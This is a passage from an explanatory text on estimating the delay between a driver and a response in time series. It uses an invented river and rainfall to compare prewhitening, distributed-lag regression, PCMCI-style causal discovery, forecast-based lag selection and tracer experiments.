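so each value of $r_k$ mixes the response at lag $k$ with the responses at neighbouring lags. Take the version of the invented river in which 0.9 of yesterday's flow remains and each millimetre of yesterday's rain adds 0.4 cubic metres per second. Rain has a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next, 0.09 over two days, and so on.

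| Lag in days (invented data) | River's response to 1 mm (m³/s) | Cross-correlation (highest = 1) | After prewhitening (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The response is largest after one day, but the cross-correlation peaks at two. The peak is even harder to locate when the driver changes slowly. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.95 and the earlier coefficients of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for lags 0 to 3, the four cross-correlations would lie within about 5% of one another, and sampling error could put the peak at any of the four lags.

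*On the graph-theoretical interpretation of Pearson correlations in a multivariate process* (2013) reports that the cross-correlation between El Niño and the temperature of the tropical North Atlantic peaks at lag 5, but a method that accounts for each series' own past finds the link at lag 3. At lag 3, the plain correlation is 0.35 and the adjusted one is 0.10.

Autocorrelation also makes unrelated series look related. For two independent series without autocorrelation, about 95% of cross-correlations lie within $\pm 2/\sqrt{N}$, or ±0.033 for ten years of daily values. If both series have a day-to-day correlation of 0.95, the range widens to about ±0.15. *Nonlinear multivariate analysis of Neurophysiological Signals* describes a common remedy, which is to generate many independent signals with the same autocorrelation and see how large their cross-correlations get by chance. This guards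 against a false link but does not correct a peak at the wrong lag.

### Prewhitening

Prewhitening removes the driver's autocorrelation before the comparison:

1. Subtract the average seasonal cycle from both records. Otherwise, a wet season that coincides with high flow produces correlations at many lags.
2. Predict each day's rain from the days before and keep the errors. For the invented rain, apart from a constant, the error is $\text{rain}(t) - 0.3\,\text{rain}(t-1)$.
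3. Check that the errors are uncorrelated from day to day. If they are not, add more lags to the prediction.
4. Apply the same formula, with the same coefficients, to the flow: $\text{flow}(t) - 0.3\,\text{flow}(t-1)$.
5. Calculate the cross-correlation of the two new series. Multiplying it by the ratio of their standard deviations, flow over rain, gives the response in cubic metres per second per millimetre.

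If the same filter is applied to the rain and the flow, the filtered flow responds to the filtered rain exactly as the original flow responds to the original rain. Because the filtered rain has no autocorrelation, every term in the sum except the one with $l = k$ is zero. The last column of the table therefore has the same shape as the true response.

Some analysts filter each series with its own formula. For this river, that would turn the flow into $\text{flow}(t) - 1.2\,\text{flow}(t-1) + 0.27\,\text{flow}(t-2)$, which, apart from a constant, equals 0.4 times yesterday's rain error from step 2. The cross-correlation with the rain errors would then be a single spike at lag 1 and would not show the slow recession. Prewhitening also assumes a fixed linear response. If wet ground sheds water faster than dry ground, the estimate averages over both.

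### Distributed-lag regression

A distributed-lag regression estimates the whole response at once:

$$\text{flow}(t) = a + \sum_{l=0}^{L}\beta_l\,\text{rain}(t-l) + \varepsilon_t$$

Each $\beta_l$ is the change in flow $l$ days after an extra millimetre of rain, with rain on the other days in the window held fixed. The average delay is $\sum_l l\beta_l / \sum_l \beta_l$, which is about 1.4 days for the coefficients 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The errors $\varepsilon_t$ are usually correlated from day to day, so the analyst needs standard errors that allow for that correlation.

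Tomorrow's rain cannot raise today's flow, so adding it to the model is a useful test. A clear positive coefficient suggests that the rain and flow records define the day differently. The Australian convention could cause this mismatch, because it dates each 24-hour rainfall total by the morning on which the period ends.

The window must cover the whole response. In the river that keeps 0.9 of its flow, 22 days of rain capture 90% of the effect. Past flow can replace most of these columns, as in the version that Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, trace to the economist Clive Granger:

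$$\text{flow}(t) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q}\alpha_q\,\text{flow}(t-q) + \sum_{q=1}^{Q}\beta_q\,\text{rain}(t-q) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\beta_q$ measures only part of the response, so the analyst has to calculate the full response step by step from $h_l = \beta_l + \sum_q \alpha_q h_{l-q}$. For this river, an analyst who used $\beta_1$ alone would infer a delay of one day, although the average delay is ten days. The rain terms start at lag 1, so they would miss most of a response that takes six hours unless the analyst adds lag 0.

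### Causal discovery

Causal discovery methods test several possible drivers together to find links that remain after accounting for the others. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) introduced PCMCI, which has two stages. The first starts with every variable at every allowed lag as a possible cause of today's flow and discards those that add nothing beyond stronger candidates. The second tests each remaining link while holding fixed the other likely causes of the flow and the likely causes of the driver. For example, a test of yesterday's rain could hold fixed yesterday's flow and the rain of two days ago, so that the rain's autocorrelation is not mistaken for an effect.

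The proof that PCMCI finds the true links requires unlimited data and several assumptions. Causal sufficiency means that no unmeasured variable drives two of the measured ones. An analyst with only the gauge west of the invented river would violate this assumption, because the same storm wets that gauge and, a day later, the river's own basin. PCMCI could then report a one-day effect of western rain. Faithfulness rules out effects that cancel exactly, as when a dam operator holds back exactly the water that the rain adds. The causal Markov condition requires that, once a variable's direct causes are known, its more distant causes add no information about it. PCMCI also assumes that no effect occurs within a single time step, which a six-hour delay in daily data violates, and that the links stay the same throughout the record. Frozen ground in winter or a new reading time at the gauge would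 violate the last assumption.

Later versions relax some of these conditions. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, proposed PCMCI+ for data too coarse to resolve the delay. It allows links within a time step but still assumes causal sufficiency. It could find a same-day effect of rain, but not how many hours the effect takes. LPCMCI does not assume causal sufficiency and can mark a pair of variables as sharing a hidden cause, though Butler and colleagues note that it does not identify that cause. It also needs more computing time.

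PCMCI can recover lags well when the assumptions hold. In *Time series causal discovery with variable lags*, Petrungaro and Constantinou (2026) simulated eight variables over 1,000 time steps, with true lags of 1 to 6. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. A perfect score is 1. PCMCI scored between 0.81 and 0.89 when a link counted as correct only at its exact lag. LPCMCI, with a restricted search to save time, scored between 0.30 and 0.41. The simulations added no persistence to the variables, which makes neighbouring lags easier to separate than in a river.

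In another set of simulations, some drivers acted at more than one lag. PCMCI recovered the complete set of lags for 77% of those driver-response pairs. Petrungaro and Constantinou's method never did, because it allows only one lag per pair. They prove that if each pair has $K$ true lagged links, such a method can find at most one in $K$ of them. For the invented river with effects at lags 0 to 3, it would find at most one of the four lags, and the strongest, lag 1, carries only half of the response.

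PCMCI and PCMCI+ perform worse on harder tests. In *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026), PCMCI's estimate of the longest lag had a typical error of 1.2 steps, although it could choose only from lags 1 to 5. In *DCD* (2026), PCMCI+ found less than a third of the true links, and the number of wrong or missing links rose from 10.8 to 17.8 as the true lag grew from 2 to 4.

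Causal discovery is harder still on real rivers. In *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on flow records taken every 15 minutes at German gauging stations. Their own method did best, with an F1 of 0.30 to 0.34 for a flood on the Elbe and no more than 0.20 for the larger networks in Bavaria and East Germany. It reached about 0.86 on simulated data. PCMCI+ did not finish within the three-hour limit. Finding the delay between one rain gauge and one flow gauge is a much smaller problem, but these scores are a reason not to rely on causal discovery alone.

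### When the true lag is outside the window

All of these methods need a maximum lag, and none can return a longer delay. In Petrungaro and Constantinou's simulations, a method restricted to lag 1 had an exact-lag F1 score of 0.47 when most delays were short and 0.01 when most were long.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues varied the window directly. They generated data with a lag setting of 3, 5 or 10 steps and recorded the share of true links their method found:

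| Lag setting of the data | Lags up to 3 allowed | Lags up to 5 allowed | Lags up to 10 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| 5 | 22% | 28% | 30% |
| 10 | 32% | 35% | 39% |

The method lost links when the window was too short, but a window that was too long did little harm. When lags were long, it missed most links even with a long enough window, so failure to find a slow effect is weak evidence that none exists. In every case, at least 80% of the links it reported were real. In their tests on real data, Zhao, Guo and colleagues merged all lags into one link per pair before scoring. If they did the same in these tests, a link at the wrong lag would count as correct.

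*Coarse-to-Fine Learning of Dynamic Causal Structures* (2026) also recommends a window slightly longer than the expected lag. When the true maximum lag was 3, its method found more true links as the window grew from 1 to 5, but performed worse when the window was much too long. The test discarded any links beyond lag 3 before scoring, so it understates the false links that a long window can add.

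A window that is too short can also put the effect at the wrong lag, just as a missing column does in a forecasting model. Suppose a slowly varying driver with a day-to-day correlation of 0.95 acts only after five days, with a coefficient of 0.4. A model with a window ending at lag 3 would give lag 3 a coefficient of 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36. A peak at the last lag is therefore a reason to extend the window.

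### What forecasting accuracy reveals

An analyst could also train one model for each candidate delay and choose the delay that forecasts best. Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, work out when this choice can be trusted. In their simplest case, the outcome depends on a driver at one delay, plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Using the wrong delay raises the mean squared error by $\Delta$. With $n$ observations and known coefficients, the best possible test between two delays makes a mistake with probability

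$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n\Delta}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the wrong delay raises the error by only 1% of the noise variance, 100 days of data leave a 31% chance of a mistake. Ten years of data reduce it to about 0.1%. A tiny difference in accuracy can thus be strong evidence, provided it accumulates over a long record. Errors in river forecasts tend to persist for days, so ten years of flow contain fewer independent observations than this calculation assumes.

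The difference shrinks when the model can use past outcomes and refit its coefficients, because both help the wrong delay make up for the missing one. In one of Qian and Qian's examples, it fell from 0.069 to 0.046. They summarise the difficulty in a stability ratio:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\min}}{2\tau}$$

Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest increase in error that any wrong delay would cause under ideal conditions, and $\tau$ is the largest gap between a candidate delay's measured error and its ideal error. If $S$ is above 1, the true delay must have the lowest measured error.

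In a deliberately difficult test, with training samples as small as 16 rows, choosing the delay that gave the most accurate forecasts led to the wrong delay in 38% of 5,184 selections by neural networks and 37.5% of those by linear regression. The ratio exceeded 1 in only 84 of the neural network selections and 96 of the linear regression selections, all of them correct, as the proof requires. In an easier test with larger samples, 99.7% of selections were correct.

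For a real river, nobody knows the ideal errors, so an analyst cannot calculate $S$. The analyst can instead compare the candidate delays separately in each year. If lag 1 does better than lag 2 in nearly every year, the result is unlikely to come from a few storms, though an error in the gauge's clock could still cause it.

### Three tests that use the time of day

Suppose the daily analysis points to lag 1, and the analyst wants to know whether the river takes 6 or 24 hours to respond. The analyst can use hourly records to find out in three ways.

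The most direct check is to repeat the prewhitened cross-correlation or the distributed-lag regression with hourly values. A 6-hour delay should produce a peak at lag 6, and a 24-hour delay should produce one at lag 24. Butler and colleagues warn that coarse sampling can make a clear delay look like an effect within one time step. Hourly data avoid this problem but need 72 lags to cover three days. Zhao, Guo and colleagues instead made their water treatment plant records coarser, merging one-second values into five-second steps because the plant's responses took more than ten seconds. A peak at lag 24 needs further checking because a daily cycle can also create one. For example, storms may usually come in the afternoon and a dam may release water at a fixed hour. Subtracting the average for each hour of the day removes this shared pattern.

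The analyst can also add the hourly values into days that begin at different hours. Moving both records together leaves a 24-hour delay on the next date every time. A 6-hour delay depends on when it rains. If all the rain falls evenly between 15:00 and 21:00, half of the responses come on the next date when the day starts at midnight, none when it starts at noon, and all of them when it starts at 21:00. If rain is equally likely at any hour, the share stays at a quarter whatever the starting hour, and it is more informative to move only the flow day:

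| Start of the flow day (rain day starts at midnight) | 6-hour delay | 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 75% lag 0, 25% lag 1 | 100% lag 1 |
| 06:00 | 100% lag 0 | 25% lag 0, 75% lag 1 |
| 12:00 | 25% lag −1, 75% lag 0 | 50% lag 0, 50% lag 1 |
| 18:00 | 50% lag −1, 50% lag 0 | 75% lag 0, 25% lag 1 |

The whole response falls on a single lag when the flow day starts later than the rain day by exactly the delay. That difference is 6 hours in one column and 0 or 24 hours in the other. A lag of −1 means the response is dated earlier than the rain.

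Splitting storms by time of day works even if the rain data are hourly and the flow data only daily. Suppose each day starts at midnight. If the delay is 6 hours, the flow responds on the same date to short storms before 18:00 and on the next date to later ones. If the delay is 24 hours, it responds on the next date to both groups. The delay is 24 minus the hour at which the response changes date. Afternoon storms may be more intense than night-time ones and run off faster, so the analyst should compare storms of similar size on similarly wet ground.

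### Tracers, releases and shocks

An experiment avoids the problem of correlated lags because the experimenter chooses when the change begins. Hydrologists can add dye or salt to a stream and time its arrival downstream, or open a reservoir gate and time the rise at the next gauge. They can also sprinkle water on a hillside to measure the delay between the ground and the channel.

These experiments measure different delays. Dye moves with the water, but a rise in flow travels as a wave and usually arrives sooner. In a wide, shallow channel, the wave moves at roughly five-thirds of the water's speed, so if dye takes 10 hours to reach the gauge, the rise takes about 6. The rise's travel time is the relevant delay for a model that predicts flow. A reservoir release measures this time in the channel, but not the time rain takes to reach the channel.

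A natural event is sometimes as sharp a marker as a release. Baumann and McCloskey (2021), in *Timing of the solar wind propagation delay between L1 and Earth*, measured how long shocks in the solar wind take to reach the Earth from a spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres closer to the Sun. They paired 380 shocks from 1998 to 2018 with the sudden jumps in the Earth's magnetic field that followed, and accepted a pair only if five ground stations recorded the jump almost simultaneously. On 19 July 2000, the spacecraft detected a shock at 14:48:35 and the stations recorded the jump at 15:27:00, a delay of 38 minutes. The time resolution of the instruments alone makes each measurement uncertain by at least 2 minutes.

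The delays ranged from about 20 minutes for the fastest shocks to nearly 90 for the slowest, so no single lag would describe them all. Baumann and McCloskey searched only between 15 and 90 minutes after each shock, so longer delays could not enter the record. As a physical check on the July shock, dividing distance by speed gives a delay of 44 minutes, or 39 after accounting for the direction of the shock front. In hourly averages, a delay of 38 minutes would appear as lag 1 for 63% of shocks and as lag 0 for the rest.

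### Outcomes for the rain and river

The tables below give the expected result of each check for five versions of the invented river. The river responds after 24 hours unless the row gives another delay, rain is equally likely at any hour, and both days start at midnight. Retraining uses rain at lags 0 to 7 and omits past flow. The analyses of daily records also omit past flow, except causal discovery, which includes it as a possible cause.

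| Case (invented data) | One-day pulse in the model | Retraining | Marginal and conditional values | Prewhitened cross-correlation and distributed lags | Causal discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and river agree on one day | Response at lag 1 | Lag 1 stays on top | Both credit mainly lag 1 | Peak at lag 1 | Rain to flow at lag 1 |
| Model uses lag 1 because the table offers nothing else; the river takes 48 hours | Weak response at lag 1 | Credit moves to lag 2 | Identical, with one column | Peak at lag 2 | Rain to flow at lag 2 |
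| The day boundary splits a 6-hour delay | 75% at lag 0, 25% at lag 1 | Split remains | Both credit lags 0 and 1 | Coefficients in the ratio 75 to 25 | Lags 0 and 1 with PCMCI+; PCMCI's assumptions fail |
| Past flow hides a long response | Lag 1 only with recorded flows; long tail with predictions fed back | Credit spreads over lags 1 to 7 | Both credit past flow as well as rain | Peak at lag 1, then a long tail | Rain to flow and flow to flow, both at lag 1 |
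| The explanation method adds an echo at lag 2 | Nothing at lag 2 | Lag 1 on top; the echo returns in conditional values | Only conditional values credit lag 2 | Nothing at lag 2 | No link at lag 2 |

| Case (invented data) | Hourly records | Flow day moved to 06:00 | Storms before and after 18:00 | Experiment covering the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and river agree on one day | Peak at 24 hours | 25% lag 0, 75% lag 1 | Next date for both | Rise after 24 hours |
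| Model uses lag 1 because the table offers nothing else; the river takes 48 hours | Peak at 48 hours | 25% lag 1, 75% lag 2 | Two dates later for both | Rise after 48 hours |
| The day boundary splits a 6-hour delay | Peak at 6 hours | 100% lag 0 | Same date before, next date after | Rise after 6 hours |
| Past flow hides a long response | Rise at 24 hours, then a slow decline over days | Part of the response moves to lag 0; the tail remains | First rise on the next date for both, with a long tail | Rise after 24 hours, then a slow decline over days |
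| The explanation method adds an echo at lag 2 | Peak at 24 hours, nothing at 48 | 25% lag 0, 75% lag 1 | Next date for both, no second rise | One rise after 24 hours |
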